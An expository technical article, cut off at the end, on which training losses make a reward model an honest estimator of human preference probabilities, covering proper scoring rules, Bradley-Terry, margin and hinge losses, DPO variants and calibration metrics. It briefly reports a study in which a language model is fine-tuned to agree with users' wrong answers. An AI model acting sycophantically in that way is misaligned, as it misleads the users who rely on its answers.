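# Which training objectives make a reward model an honest estimator of preference

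## Reward models, preference probabilities and proper scoring rules

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores a language model's responses or predicts which of two responses a person will prefer. Developers use it in place of human judges because reinforcement learning needs far more judgments than people can supply. They collect a limited set of human comparisons, fit a reward model to them, and then train the language model (the *policy*) to produce responses with high predicted scores. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes this two-stage pipeline, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

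The policy learns about human preferences through the reward model's numbers. If the reward model reports 99% where people split 70 to 30, the policy is trained as if nearly everyone agreed. Whether that happens depends partly on the reward model's training objective. Some objectives reach their optimum exactly at the true preference probability, while others reach it at a more extreme value. The theory that distinguishes them long predates language models and comes mostly from weather forecasting.

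### Labels and the preference probability

The raw material is a comparison. *Users as Annotators* (2025) describes the standard recipe: take a prompt $x$, draw two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ independently from the language model, show both to an annotator, and record $z = 1$ if the annotator prefers the first and $z = 0$ if the second. The label is a random variable, because a different annotator might have chosen differently. The *preference probability* is

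$$p^*(x, y_1, y_2) = P(z = 1 \mid x, y_1, y_2),$$

the chance that a rater drawn from the target population prefers the first response. "Target population" matters here: change who does the rating and $p^*$ changes with it.

Nobody observes $p^*$ directly, but it can be estimated by having several raters judge the same pair. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) does this, using the fraction of annotators who prefer a response as a "soft label". The estimate is rough when there are few raters, and one of the datasets in that work has only three to five annotators per response. With five raters and a true $p^*$ of 0.7, the observed fraction has a standard deviation of about 0.2, and the majority prefers the less popular response about 16% of the time. Replacing the votes with their majority also changes the target, so a model that learns the majority labels perfectly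 will output 0.84 for this pair instead of 0.7.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), a position paper, argues that disagreement between annotators reflects genuine diversity and that calling it labelling noise is a mistake. For example, 60% of annotators might like direct answers while 40% like nuanced caveats. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large effort to curate preference data, points to a second source of disagreement. Even trained annotators kept meeting pairs that were ambiguous or depended on context, and some preferences looked "inherently ill-defined". $p^*$ cannot distinguish these sources, because it is 0.6 both when 60% of annotators always prefer one response and when every annotator prefers that response 60% of the time.

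The position paper objects that training on averaged preferences optimises for directness and fails the other 40%. That is a fair objection to the resulting policy, but the probability 0.6 still reflects the minority's preference. That information is lost only when somebody rounds 0.6 up to 1 or picks whichever response scores higher. A developer who wants personalised models can define $p^*$ over a narrower population, and everything below still applies. But a well-defined $p^*$ may still be hard to learn from a finite set of conflicting labels. In early experiments, the Skywork team found that mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to learn spurious correlations, such as favouring certain text formats.

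### Scoring rules and strict propriety

A *scoring rule* $S(q, z)$ assigns a loss to a stated probability $q$ once the outcome $z$ is in. (Some authors use rewards instead of losses, which flips every sign and changes nothing else.) If the first response wins with probability $p$, the expected loss of reporting $q$ is

$$S(q; p) = p\,S(q, 1) + (1 - p)\,S(q, 0).$$

The rule is *proper* if $S(p; p) \le S(q; p)$ for every $p$ and $q$, so that no report beats the truth on average. It is *strictly proper* if equality holds only at $q = p$. Under a merely proper rule, other reports may do as well as the truth. *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (Hilfiker, Brack and Sterchi, 2026) notes that under a strictly proper rule, any misreport carries a strictly positive expected penalty. An objective *elicits* a quantity if reporting that quantity is its unique optimum, so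 a strictly proper rule elicits $p^*$ and a merely proper one may not.

Two strictly proper rules account for most of what people use:

$$\text{Brier}(q, z) = (q - z)^2, \qquad \text{Log}(q, z) = -z \log q - (1 - z)\log(1 - q).$$

The log score is known in machine learning as cross-entropy loss, and the standard reward-model loss, built on the Bradley-Terry model, is a version of it. In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) trace the idea of proper scoring to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 sought a score that weather forecasters could not improve by misreporting their beliefs. John McCarthy stated the modern definition in 1956.

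In that literature, a forecaster is honest if she says what she believes. A reward model has no obvious private belief, so here an *honest estimator* is a reward model whose predicted probability equals $p^*$ for each pair. The theory still applies because, by a theorem in Waghmare and Ziegel, a scoring rule is strictly proper if and only if minimising its average over random inputs and outcomes recovers the true conditional probability at almost every input. For a reward model, the input is the prompt with its two responses, and the outcome is one annotator's verdict. Single 0/1 labels therefore suffice as training data, with no need for labelled probabilities, provided there are enough of them and the model is flexible enough to represent $p^*$.

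### One pair, four losses

For a pair with $p^* = 0.7$, we can compare four reports under the two rules above and two other rules that look just as reasonable, absolute error and zero-one loss. Absolute error is $|q - z|$. Zero-one loss is the error rate, or one minus accuracy. It is 1 if $q$ falls on the wrong side of 0.5, 0 if it falls on the right side, and 0.5 if $q$ is exactly 0.5.

| Report $q$ | Brier | Log | Absolute error | Zero-one |
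|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | **0.21** | **0.61** | 0.42 | **0.30** |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 | **0.30** |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | ∞ | **0.30** | **0.30** |

(Expected losses, natural logarithms; bold marks the lowest value in each column.)

The Brier column follows from expanding the expected loss, $0.7(1-q)^2 + 0.3q^2 = 0.21 + (q - 0.7)^2$. The first term is the same for every report $q$, and the second is the squared distance from the true probability. For the log score, setting the derivative $-0.7/q + 0.3/(1-q)$ to zero gives $q = 0.7$. The two rules differ in how heavily they penalize a given error: reports of 0.5 and 0.9 have the same expected Brier loss because both are 0.2 from the truth, but the log score penalizes the overconfident 0.9 more and gives a report of 0 or 1 an infinite expected loss.

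Absolute error, by contrast, rewards exaggeration. Its expected value is $0.7(1-q) + 0.3q = 0.7 - 0.4q$, so each 0.1 increase in $q$ lowers the expected error by 0.04, and the best report is 1.0. After any single outcome, absolute error does reward the closer report, but it penalizes large misses too lightly to discourage exaggeration. Moving from 0.9 to 1.0 reduces the error by 0.1 seven times in ten and increases it by 0.1 three times in ten, so the expected error falls. Under Brier, the same move reduces the loss by 0.01 seven times in ten and increases it by 0.19 three times in ten, so the expected loss rises.

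None of this is new. The teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) set it as an exercise, and Wilson (2008) warned meteorologists that mean absolute probability error is improper despite its appealing simplicity. People still reach for it. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, trained a language model to agree with users' wrong answers and measured what happened to its confidence. An appendix then sketches a remedy, which Sahoo did not test: add to the reward the term

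$$r_{\text{cal}} = -\left|\hat p - \mathbf{1}[\text{answer correct}]\right|,$$

where $\hat p$ is the model's probability for the option it selects. The stated rationale is that this term peaks when confidence matches correctness. After the fact, it does. Before the fact, a model with a 70% chance of being right expects $-0.42$ from stating 0.7 and $-0.30$ from stating 1.0. The term therefore pays for exactly the confidence inflation it was supposed to discourage, on every question where the model is more likely right than wrong. (Where it is more likely wrong, the term pushes confidence as low as it will go.) Squaring the difference would fix it.

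The same rule also appears in another form in *Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026), which defines "two proper scoring rules" for predictions of an expert's answers. One is a Brier score, which is proper. The other is the average probability placed on the true answer, which for a yes/no outcome equals one minus the absolute error. With more than two possible answers, it is still linear in the reported probabilities, so a forecaster maximises the expected score by putting all the probability on the most likely answer. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) had already shown in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that this "linear score" is improper, despite what they call its intuitive appeal.

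Accuracy fails less severely than absolute error. When the true probability is 0.7, every report above 0.5 has the same expected zero-one loss of 0.30. The rule is therefore proper, since 0.7 is among the best reports, but not strictly proper, and training on it neither rewards nor penalizes exaggeration. *Properization* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2018) shows how to repair an improper rule by replacing each forecast with the report that would minimize expected loss if the forecast were correct, then scoring that report. Applying this repair to absolute error gives zero-one loss, so once forecasters respond to the incentives of absolute error, it measures nothing beyond accuracy.

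*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) compares asking a language model to state the distribution of annotators' labels with sampling its verdict many times and counting the results. Across 120 controlled settings, stated distributions predicted the spread of human labels significantly better, while counting predicted the majority label better. A developer who chose between the methods on majority labels alone would therefore have chosen the worse estimator of $p^*$.

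### Where proper rules come from

Checking rules one at a time gets tedious, and a result that goes back to McCarthy and to Leonard Savage makes it unnecessary. In the form that Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, give for yes/no events, every proper rule (up to technical conditions) looks like

$$S(q, z) = \phi(z) - \phi(q) - \phi'(q)(z - q)$$

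for some convex function $\phi$. Geometrically, draw the tangent to the curve $\phi$ at the reported probability $q$; the loss is the vertical gap between curve and tangent at the outcome. Averaging over outcomes shows that the extra expected loss from reporting $q$ when the truth is $p$ is $\phi(p) - \phi(q) - \phi'(q)(p - q)$, which is the same gap measured at $p$. A convex curve never dips below its tangents, so the gap is never negative. If the curve is strictly convex, the gap is zero only at $q = p$. Choosing $\phi(t) = t^2$ gives the Brier score and an extra loss of $(q-p)^2$. Choosing $\phi(t) = t\log t + (1-t)\log(1-t)$ gives the log score, and the extra loss becomes the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the standard information-theoretic measure of how far one distribution lies from another. Zero-one loss comes from the V-shaped function $\max(t, 1-t)$. This is convex but made of two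 straight pieces, so the tangent at 0.9 is also the tangent at 0.7, and the rule cannot separate the two reports.

Checking that an honest forecaster's expected loss has the right curvature is not enough to show that a scoring rule is proper. As Brehmer and Gneiting point out, absolute error and the Brier score share the same honest-forecaster curve, but absolute error lacks the tangent property. The honest entries in the table are 0.42 for absolute error and 0.21 for the Brier score. This factor of two disappears if one uses Brier's original form, which sums the squared errors over both outcomes.

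There are infinitely many convex functions, so there are infinitely many strictly proper rules, and they can rank imperfect forecasters differently. Dimitriadis and colleagues found this in solar-flare prediction, where the ASSA forecasts beat the MCSTAT forecasts on the Brier score, 0.184 to 0.193, but lost on the log score. MCSTAT's log score was 0.587 and ASSA's was infinite, which can only happen when a forecaster gives zero probability to something that then occurs. Whether one such error should outweigh all of a forecaster's other predictions is a matter of taste. The economist Reinhard Selten thought it should not, and objected to the log score for that reason. The choice of rule makes a difference only when a model falls short of the optimum.

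### Calibration is weaker than honesty

Researchers usually measure *calibration*, which means that among all pairs to which the model gives probability $q$, the first response wins a fraction $q$ of the time. An honest estimator is calibrated, but the converse is false. The standard counterexample is a forecaster who always reports the base rate. Gneiting and Raftery note that such forecasts are calibrated by construction but often lack sharpness, meaning that they are too spread out to be informative.

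A reward model can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for training a policy. Suppose people split 70 to 30 on every pair in a test set, and a coin flip decides which response appears first. Then $p^*$, the probability that a person prefers the first response, is 0.7 for half the pairs and 0.3 for the other half, so the first response wins half the time overall. A model that ignores its input and always reports 0.5 is perfectly calibrated on this test set, but it never ranks one response above the other.

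The Brier score catches this, and a standard decomposition shows how. Write $c(q)$ for the frequency with which the first response wins among pairs given probability $q$, and $r$ for the overall frequency. Then

$$\mathbb{E}(q - z)^2 = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}(q - c(q))^2}_{\text{calibration error}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}(c(q) - r)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{r(1 - r)}_{\text{outcome variance}}.$$

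The first term is the penalty for miscalibration. Resolution is a credit for sorting pairs into groups whose outcomes really differ. The last term depends only on the data. On the coin-flip test set:

| Reports | Calibration error | Resolution | Outcome variance | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 or 0.3 (honest) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
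| 1.0 or 0.0 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

The model that outputs 0.9 correctly identifies which response people prefer, but it overstates the preference so much that it scores the same as the model with no information. The solar-flare forecasts show the opposite pattern. ASSA's calibration error was 0.007, practically the same as the best forecaster's 0.006, but its resolution was less than half as large (0.035 against 0.073). Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, extends the decomposition beyond squared error to strictly proper scores for outcomes with any finite number of values.

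Many calibrated models are neither constant nor honest. For example, a reward model that used only response length, and reported the true win rate for each combination of lengths, would be calibrated. The Brier score helps distinguish such a model from an honest one, because its expected value is $\mathbb{E}[p^*(1-p^*)] + \mathbb{E}(q - p^*)^2$, and only an honest model brings the second term to zero. The first term is the lowest achievable Brier score, and two raters per pair are enough to estimate it. Two independent raters disagree about a pair with probability $2p^*(1-p^*)$, so the lowest achievable score is half the disagreement rate. On the coin-flip test set, raters disagree 42% of the time, so that score is 0.21. This estimate works only if the raters are independent draws from the target population.

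Most papers report a cruder number, the *expected calibration error* (ECE). To compute it, sort the $N$ predictions into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by stated probability, take the gap in each bin between the average stated probability $\bar q_m$ and the observed frequency $\bar z_m$, and average the gaps in proportion to bin size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\left|\bar z_m - \bar q_m\right|.$$

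ECE measures only calibration, so the constant 0.5 model gets a perfect score of zero. ECE also depends on the choice of bins, and extreme choices can give absurd results. If the whole coin-flip test set goes into a single bin, the model that reports only 1.0 and 0.0 gets an ECE of zero, because its average report and the average outcome are both 0.5. If every prediction gets its own bin, ECE becomes mean absolute error, which gives the honest model a worse score (0.42) than the exaggerating one (0.30). Sensible binning avoids both extremes, but the result still depends on which bins are chosen. Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend replacing hand-picked bins with a fitted non-decreasing curve of observed frequency against stated probability, and reporting the calibration part of the Brier score computed from that curve.

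Sampling noise is another problem. Sahoo measured an ECE of 0.097 (95% interval 0.075 to 0.126) for an untouched base model on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, using 11 bins of equal size. The sycophancy-trained model had an ECE of 0.103, but the difference is too small to distinguish from chance with a sample of that size.

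## Pairwise losses on a scalar score: Bradley-Terry and its variants

A scoring rule grades a probability, but most reward models do not output one. The usual design is a language model with one extra linear layer, which turns the model's internal state at the end of a response into a single number, the score $r(x, y)$. To predict a comparison, one takes the gap between two scores,

$$d = r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2),$$

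and converts it to a probability with a *link function*, such as the sigmoid $\sigma(d) = 1/(1 + e^{-d})$. The resulting probability can be honest only if the link matches the training loss. Researchers have modified the loss in many ways, and for most of the modified versions the sigmoid is the wrong link.

### The Bradley-Terry loss is the log score

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model of paired comparisons in 1952. It gives each competitor a positive strength and sets the chance of winning to that competitor's share of the two strengths combined. If the strengths are exponentials of scores, this becomes

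$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(d).$$

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) fits the model by maximum likelihood, which gives the loss $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$. No label appears in this formula because the label has already decided which response to call "chosen". Put the label $z$ back, and the loss on a pair is

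$$-z \log \sigma(d) - (1 - z)\log(1 - \sigma(d)),$$

which is the log score of the report $q = \sigma(d)$.

Strict propriety carries over to the gap. Averaging over annotators and differentiating with respect to $d$ gives

$$-p^*(1 - \sigma(d)) + (1 - p^*)\,\sigma(d) = \sigma(d) - p^*.$$

The expected loss falls as $d$ increases while $\sigma(d)$ is below $p^*$ and rises once $\sigma(d)$ is above it, so its only minimum is at $d = \log\frac{p^*}{1 - p^*}$, the log odds of the preference. For $p^* = 0.7$, that gap is 0.85. Any other gap raises the expected loss by $\mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, \sigma(d))$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence associated with the log score. Minimizing the expected loss is therefore equivalent to minimizing this divergence, and *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the same equivalence for reward models used to tune diffusion models.

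According to the textbook, maximising the expected probability of the chosen response is different from maximising its expected log-probability. Without the logarithm, the loss is absolute error again, and the best score gap for a 70-30 pair is infinite. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) at one point mistakenly omits the logarithm from the loss, though the same sentence correctly calls it cross-entropy.

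Sun and colleagues also prove that, under smoothness assumptions, a neural network trained this way converges to the true preference probabilities $p^*$ as the number of comparisons grows. The score gaps converge too, but a small error in probability becomes an error in the gap about $1/(p^*(1 - p^*))$ times as large, a factor of 4.8 at $p^* = 0.7$ and 101 at $p^* = 0.99$. Sun and colleagues conclude that annotators should compare responses of fairly similar quality.

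So far the derivation has treated each pair separately. A real reward model gives each response one score and uses it in every pair that includes the response, so the log odds of preferring A to C must equal the log odds of preferring A to B plus those of preferring B to C. Cyclic preferences, for example, cannot satisfy this constraint.

### A single score is not a probability

Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt leaves the gaps between scores unchanged, so the predictions and the loss stay the same. Scores of 2.00 and 1.15 fit a 70-30 pair as well as scores of −3.00 and −3.85, but the sigmoid of the better response's score is 0.88 in the first case and 0.05 in the second. The constant can also differ from prompt to prompt, since ordinary preference data never compare responses across prompts. The loss gives these constants no meaning, and in practice the network's architecture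 and initial weights determine them.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that a single score has no intrinsic probabilistic meaning, and that uses such as routing queries or blocking unsafe answers need an additional calibration layer. That layer needs a different kind of label, because the constant cancels out of every comparison within a prompt, however many one collects. People still talk as if the score were a probability. Even the textbook that points out the shift describes a reward model's output as the probability of an input being "of high quality".

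Comparisons across prompts would help, since they leave only one constant undetermined for the whole model. Sun and colleagues recommend them for a different reason: responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, so annotators make fewer mistakes. But $p^*$ then describes an odder comparison, between how well each response answers its own prompt.

### Where the sigmoid comes from

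Sun and colleagues state assumptions under which the sigmoid is the right link. Each response has a fixed utility, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the annotator picks the response with the higher total. If the difference between two biases follows a logistic distribution, the result is the Bradley-Terry formula. If it follows a Gaussian distribution, the link is $\Phi$, the cumulative normal curve, and the result is the model L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927.

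Either link recovers the preference probability for a single pair. Training on $-\log \Phi(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ still minimises a log score, and at $p^* = 0.7$ the optimal reward gap is 0.52, which $\Phi$ converts back to 0.7. The links differ in how they combine preferences across pairs. Suppose people prefer A to B 70% of the time and B to C 70% of the time. Bradley-Terry then predicts that A beats C 84.5% of the time, and the Gaussian model predicts nearly the same, 85.3%. If both preferences are 90% instead, Bradley-Terry gives C a 1.2% chance of beating A, and the Gaussian model gives 0.5%. The choice of link therefore matters mostly for lopsided pairs, where data on upsets are scarce.

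Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Composite Binary Losses*, study this construction in general. They call a proper loss combined with a link a *composite loss*, and they characterise which losses on a gap have this form. For reward models the test is short. Let $\ell(g)$ be the training loss when the chosen response outscores the rejected one by $g$. The expected loss on a pair is $p^*\ell(d) + (1 - p^*)\ell(-d)$, and setting its derivative to zero gives

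$$p^* = \frac{\ell'(-d)}{\ell'(d) + \ell'(-d)}.$$

When the right-hand side increases strictly with $d$, it is the correct link for that loss. For Bradley-Terry it simplifies to $\sigma(d)$.

### Constant margins, hinge loss, squared loss and smoothing

Several of the variants come from *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the policy itself instead of a separate reward model. The score is $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy before training and $\beta$ is a constant. The difference between two responses' scores enters the loss in the same way as for a reward model.

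A *margin* loss, $-\log \sigma(g - m)$, penalises the model unless the chosen response wins by a comfortable amount. With $m = 1$ and $p^* = 0.7$, the optimal gap is 1.43. The sigmoid converts that to 0.81, so a developer who reads the model in the usual way sees an overconfident model, although training has worked perfectly. The formula above gives the matching link,

$$\frac{\sigma(m + d)}{\sigma(m + d) + \sigma(m - d)},$$

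and this returns 0.70. A constant margin therefore destroys no information. It also leaves the order of the responses alone, since the optimal gap is still zero at $p^* = 0.5$. The experiments of Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, roughly agree. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO, and adding a margin of 1 left its accuracy on held-out preferences at 71.2%. In a smaller experiment with 5,000 training pairs, accuracy fell from 62.8% to 61.5%.

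*Hinge loss*, $\max(0, 1 - g)$, destroys information. For $p^* = 0.7$, the expected loss falls by 0.4 per unit of gap up to $d = 1$ and rises by 0.3 per unit after that, so the minimum is at $d = 1$. The minimum is the same for every $p^*$ strictly between 0.5 and 1, so a 51-49 split and a 99-1 split produce the same gap, and no link can recover the difference. According to Chittepu and colleagues, SLiC, a method for training policies directly on preferences, uses this loss with a fixed margin. Without a margin, the loss becomes $\max(0, -g)$, which is worse because a gap of zero is optimal for every split.

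*Squared loss*, $(g - m)^2$, pulls the gap towards $m$ for annotators who prefer one response and towards $-m$ for those who prefer the other, so the optimum is the average, $d = m(2p^* - 1)$. At $m = 1$ and $p^* = 0.7$ the gap is 0.4. The sigmoid turns this into 0.60, while the correct link is linear, $q = (1 + d/m)/2$, and gives 0.70. Substituting that link into the loss produces $4m^2$ times the Brier score. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) is based on this loss and was motivated by a concern that Bradley-Terry overfits when the sampled preferences are deterministic. In that case, the optimal gap is infinite under Bradley-Terry but $m$ under IPO.

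A linear link works poorly for chains of preferences, though. If A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, each score gap should be $0.8m$. The gap between A and C is then $1.6m$, which implies an impossible probability of 1.3. The model has to distort some of the three gaps to reduce the loss, so squared loss on a scalar score suits mild preferences better than strong ones.

*Label smoothing* replaces the labels 1 and 0 with, for example, 0.9 and 0.1. When $p^* = 0.7$, the average label is then $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.66$, so a Bradley-Terry model trained on these labels estimates the preference probability as 0.66. (Some software spreads the 0.1 evenly over both outcomes, which gives 0.68.) Subtracting 0.1 from the sigmoid and dividing by 0.8 recovers $p^*$. Smoothing is a reasonable guard against extreme scores, but it does not correct labelling errors. If annotators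 mistakenly flip a tenth of their labels, the raw labels already average 0.66, and smoothing lowers the estimate further, to 0.63.

### Margins and weights that vary by pair

Annotators often record how strongly they prefer a response. The loss for the Llama 2 reward model included a margin based on these ratings. In the textbook's example, a chosen response rated 5 and a rejected one rated 2 get a margin of 3. The Llama 3 team dropped the margin after seeing its benefit shrink with scale.

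If the margin depends only on the pair, three pairs with $p^* = 0.7$ and margins of 0, 1 and 3 have optimal gaps of 0.85, 1.43 and 3.29, which the sigmoid converts to probabilities of 0.70, 0.81 and 0.96. The matching link still exists, but using it requires the pair's margin, which is unknown for new responses because they have no ratings. If the margin also depends on the annotator, even the order of the two responses can change. For example, if 55% of annotators slightly prefer the first response (margin 1) and 45% strongly prefer the second (margin 3), the optimal gap is negative, which favours the minority's choice.

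*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) moves the preference strength outside the logarithm and multiplies the whole loss by it. If a model correctly predicts a preference of strength 3 with a reward gap of 3, the plain loss is 0.05, the scaled loss 0.15 and the margin loss 0.69. According to the paper, the large margin loss on a correct prediction could push the model away from that prediction. Scaling should also make training more robust, the paper argues, because annotation errors are more common among slight preferences.

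What the scaled loss elicits depends on how the weights are set. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses a weight of 1, 3 or 10, depending on how far apart the two responses' quality grades are, and confusingly calls it a "margin". This weight is the same whichever response wins, so it cancels when the derivative is set to zero, and the loss still elicits $p^*$. The weight does not cancel if it depends on the annotator's own verdict. For example, if 70% of people slightly prefer the first response with weight 1, and 30% strongly prefer the second with weight 3, the loss elicits $0.7/(0.7 + 0.9) = 0.44$. If the strong preference has weight 10 instead, it elicits 0.19. One can defend this weighted vote as a better guide to what people care about, but it is no longer the probability that a rater prefers the first response.

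Chittepu and colleagues ask annotators which of two preferences is stronger, rather than asking for numerical ratings. The score gap in the weaker pair then serves as the margin for the stronger pair. Each example updates only the stronger pair, and always widens its gap. The gaps grew so large that they had to cap the margin to keep training stable. The method supplies information about the relative strength of preferences, but doesn't fix the relation between a gap and a probability.

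*ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model for role-playing with a "margin" $M$, which is the log-likelihood of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, both computed by the reward model's own text-generating layer. Because $M$ changes sign when the two responses are swapped, it is an offset, and the loss is ordinary Bradley-Terry on the score minus the log-likelihood. The optimal raw gap $d$ is the log odds plus $M$, and the correct link is $\sigma(d - M)$. If $M = -1$ on our 70-30 pair, the raw gap is −0.15 and the raw scores rank the responses the wrong way round. Fang and colleagues report a 13% improvement over plain Bradley-Terry in ranking role-play responses, so likelihood may well be useful information in that domain. But when they filter unlabelled data, they add $M$ to the gap, whereas training matches $d - M$ to the log odds.

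### Proper losses and models of choice

In *Principled Foundations for Preference Optimization*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give a general account of DPO and many of its descendants. They treat DPO as a combination of Leonard Savage's theory of proper losses and a theory of choice in which people pick $y_1$ over $y_2$ with probability $F(u_1 - u_2)$, for some utility $u$ and some increasing function $F$. People may also abstain, so $F(d)$ and $F(-d)$ can add up to less than 1.

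In this account, every strictly proper loss has a *canonical* link, which explains why some losses and links fit together so well. Setting the gap equal to the difference between the losses under the two outcomes, $S(q, 0) - S(q, 1)$, gives this link. For the log score the difference is $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, which gives the sigmoid. For the Brier score it is $2q - 1$, which gives IPO's linear link with $m = 1$. In both cases the expected loss has slope $q - p^*$. Zhou and colleagues warn that outside the range where the linear link gives probabilities, IPO's loss is no longer the proper one and starts to penalise a chosen response for winning by too much.

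Their main theorem applies to any strictly increasing training loss $\psi(d)$, where $d$ is the rejected score minus the chosen one, and any strictly increasing function $F$ with values between 0 and 1. For every such pair, there is a strictly proper loss $S$ for which $\psi(d) = S(F(d), 0)$. The paper's 2026 conference version, *DPO Unchained*, concludes that any such training loss can be used with any admissible model of human choice, even if the loss is not convex.

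Such a loss can still fail to elicit honest probabilities. A proper loss has one part for each outcome, and the theorem constructs $S(q, 1)$ to match a given $S(q, 0)$. Preference training never uses the constructed part. It applies $\psi$ whichever response wins, so the optimal gap depends on $\psi$ but not on $F$. If $\psi$ and $F$ are both the sigmoid, the theorem gives $S(q, 0) = q$ and $S(q, 1) = q - \log q$. This loss is strictly proper because its expected value, $q - p^* \log q$, is minimized at $q = p^*$. But training with this $\psi$ gives a loss of $q$ when the second response wins and $1 - q$ when the first wins. This is absolute error, which drives the gap to infinity.

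With better-behaved losses, the risk is converting the score gap to a probability with the wrong link. At $p^* = 0.7$, Bradley-Terry training gives a gap of 0.85, which the Gaussian link converts to 0.80 instead of 0.7. The loss and link match when the proper loss treats both outcomes symmetrically and nobody abstains, as with the log score and the sigmoid. In other cases, the formula for the correct link is more reliable than the theorem.

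Abstention also gives margins a natural interpretation. In the framework of Zhou and colleagues, a constant margin $m$ corresponds to the choice function $\sigma(d - m)$, and the probability left over after counting both directions is the probability that a person declines to choose. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *TODO*, use the same formula for ties. They note that preference datasets contain many near-equal pairs, including one where GPT-4 gave both responses 8.5 but the dataset still marked one as preferred. They assign $\sigma(d - \alpha)$ to a win for the first response, $\sigma(-d - \alpha)$ to a win for the second and the remainder to a tie, and they train on the log score over all three outcomes. This objective is strictly proper, provided one value of $\alpha$ suits every pair.

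If the data contain no ties, only the margin is left. On forced choices with $p^* = 0.7$ and a margin of 1, the optimal gap of 1.43 would imply a 61% chance for the first response, 8% for the second and 31% for abstention, although nobody abstained. Leaving out abstentions and rescaling gives the first response 0.88, which is further from the true 0.7 than the sigmoid's 0.81. Guo and colleagues apply their method to binary data too and report better results than DPO. Even if those results hold, converting the gap into a preference probability on such data requires the forced-choice link.

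### When order is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, because its purpose is to find good ones. They call this *order consistency*, meaning that the learned score is higher whenever the true reward is higher. Any increasing transformation of the true reward meets this requirement, even if it badly distorts the probabilities. As a precedent, they note that people use overconfident neural classifiers for their accuracy.

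They use this freedom to drop pairs from the training loss. Instead, they train an ordinary classifier to predict, for each response separately, whether it won its comparison, and use the classifier's log odds as the reward. With cross-entropy loss, the sigmoid of a single score is an honest estimator of the response's average win rate against the opponents in the data. However, the sigmoid of the gap between two scores no longer gives $p^*$. In the earlier example, A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% and A beats C 84.5%. If each pair is compared equally often, A wins 77% of its comparisons and B wins 50%. The gap between their scores is then 1.22, and its sigmoid is 0.77, although the true probability that A beats B is 0.70.

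The experiments cover 12,960 combinations of six language models, two datasets, three ways of sampling responses, six levels of annotation noise, three reward-model implementations, four amounts of data and five random seeds. Sun and colleagues conclude that the classifiers are an effective alternative to Bradley-Terry. The formal guarantee is less impressive, because it requires a model that agrees with the annotators on more than 85% of comparisons. In the paper's own worked examples, annotators label between 67% and 84% of pairs in line with the true reward, so even a model that ranked every pair correctly would fall short of 85%. The basic argument does not depend on the guarantee. If most annotators prefer the better response, minimising the error rate favours the right order.

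The argument is correct for *best-of-n sampling*, which generates several responses and keeps the top-scoring one. Only the order of the scores matters there, so even a hinge-trained model would work. The argument also holds for choosing which of two responses to use as the preferred one in further training, and for the contextual bandits that Sun and colleagues mention, as long as the task is just to pick the best action in each situation.

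Order alone is not enough when scores are averaged or traded off against something else. If we know only that A is better than B and B is better than C, we cannot tell whether to prefer B for certain or an even chance of A and C. Standard RLHF makes such trade-offs constantly, since it maximises average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original policy. With a penalty weight of 1 and two initially equally likely responses, the optimal policy picks the better one with probability $\sigma(d)$, where $d$ is the gap between their scores. This probability is 70% with the Bradley-Terry gap and 96% with the gap from a margin of 3. Setting thresholds for blocking or routing responses also requires more than order, as does deciding which pairs to send back for more human judgments.

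Chittepu and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that ordering pairs more accurately need not produce a better policy. One version of their method, which gave weak and strong preferences equal shares of the training data, raised accuracy on held-out preferences to 80%. Another, which sampled at random, stayed at 71%. A separate reward model scored the first version's responses higher than plain DPO's 57.8% of the time, and the second version's 62.4% of the time. In DPO the policy and the scorer are the same model, so this is not a clean test of reward models. The result still suggests that it matters which pairs a model gets right, and simple accuracy counts a 51-49 pair as much as a 99-1 pair.

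Sun and colleagues accept that calibrated probabilities are a harder goal, and they call cross-entropy "almost necessary" for it. That is too strong, since squared loss with a linear link also elicits $p^*$. In the table below, $g$ is the chosen score minus the rejected score, and the numbers are for a pair with $p^* = 0.7$.

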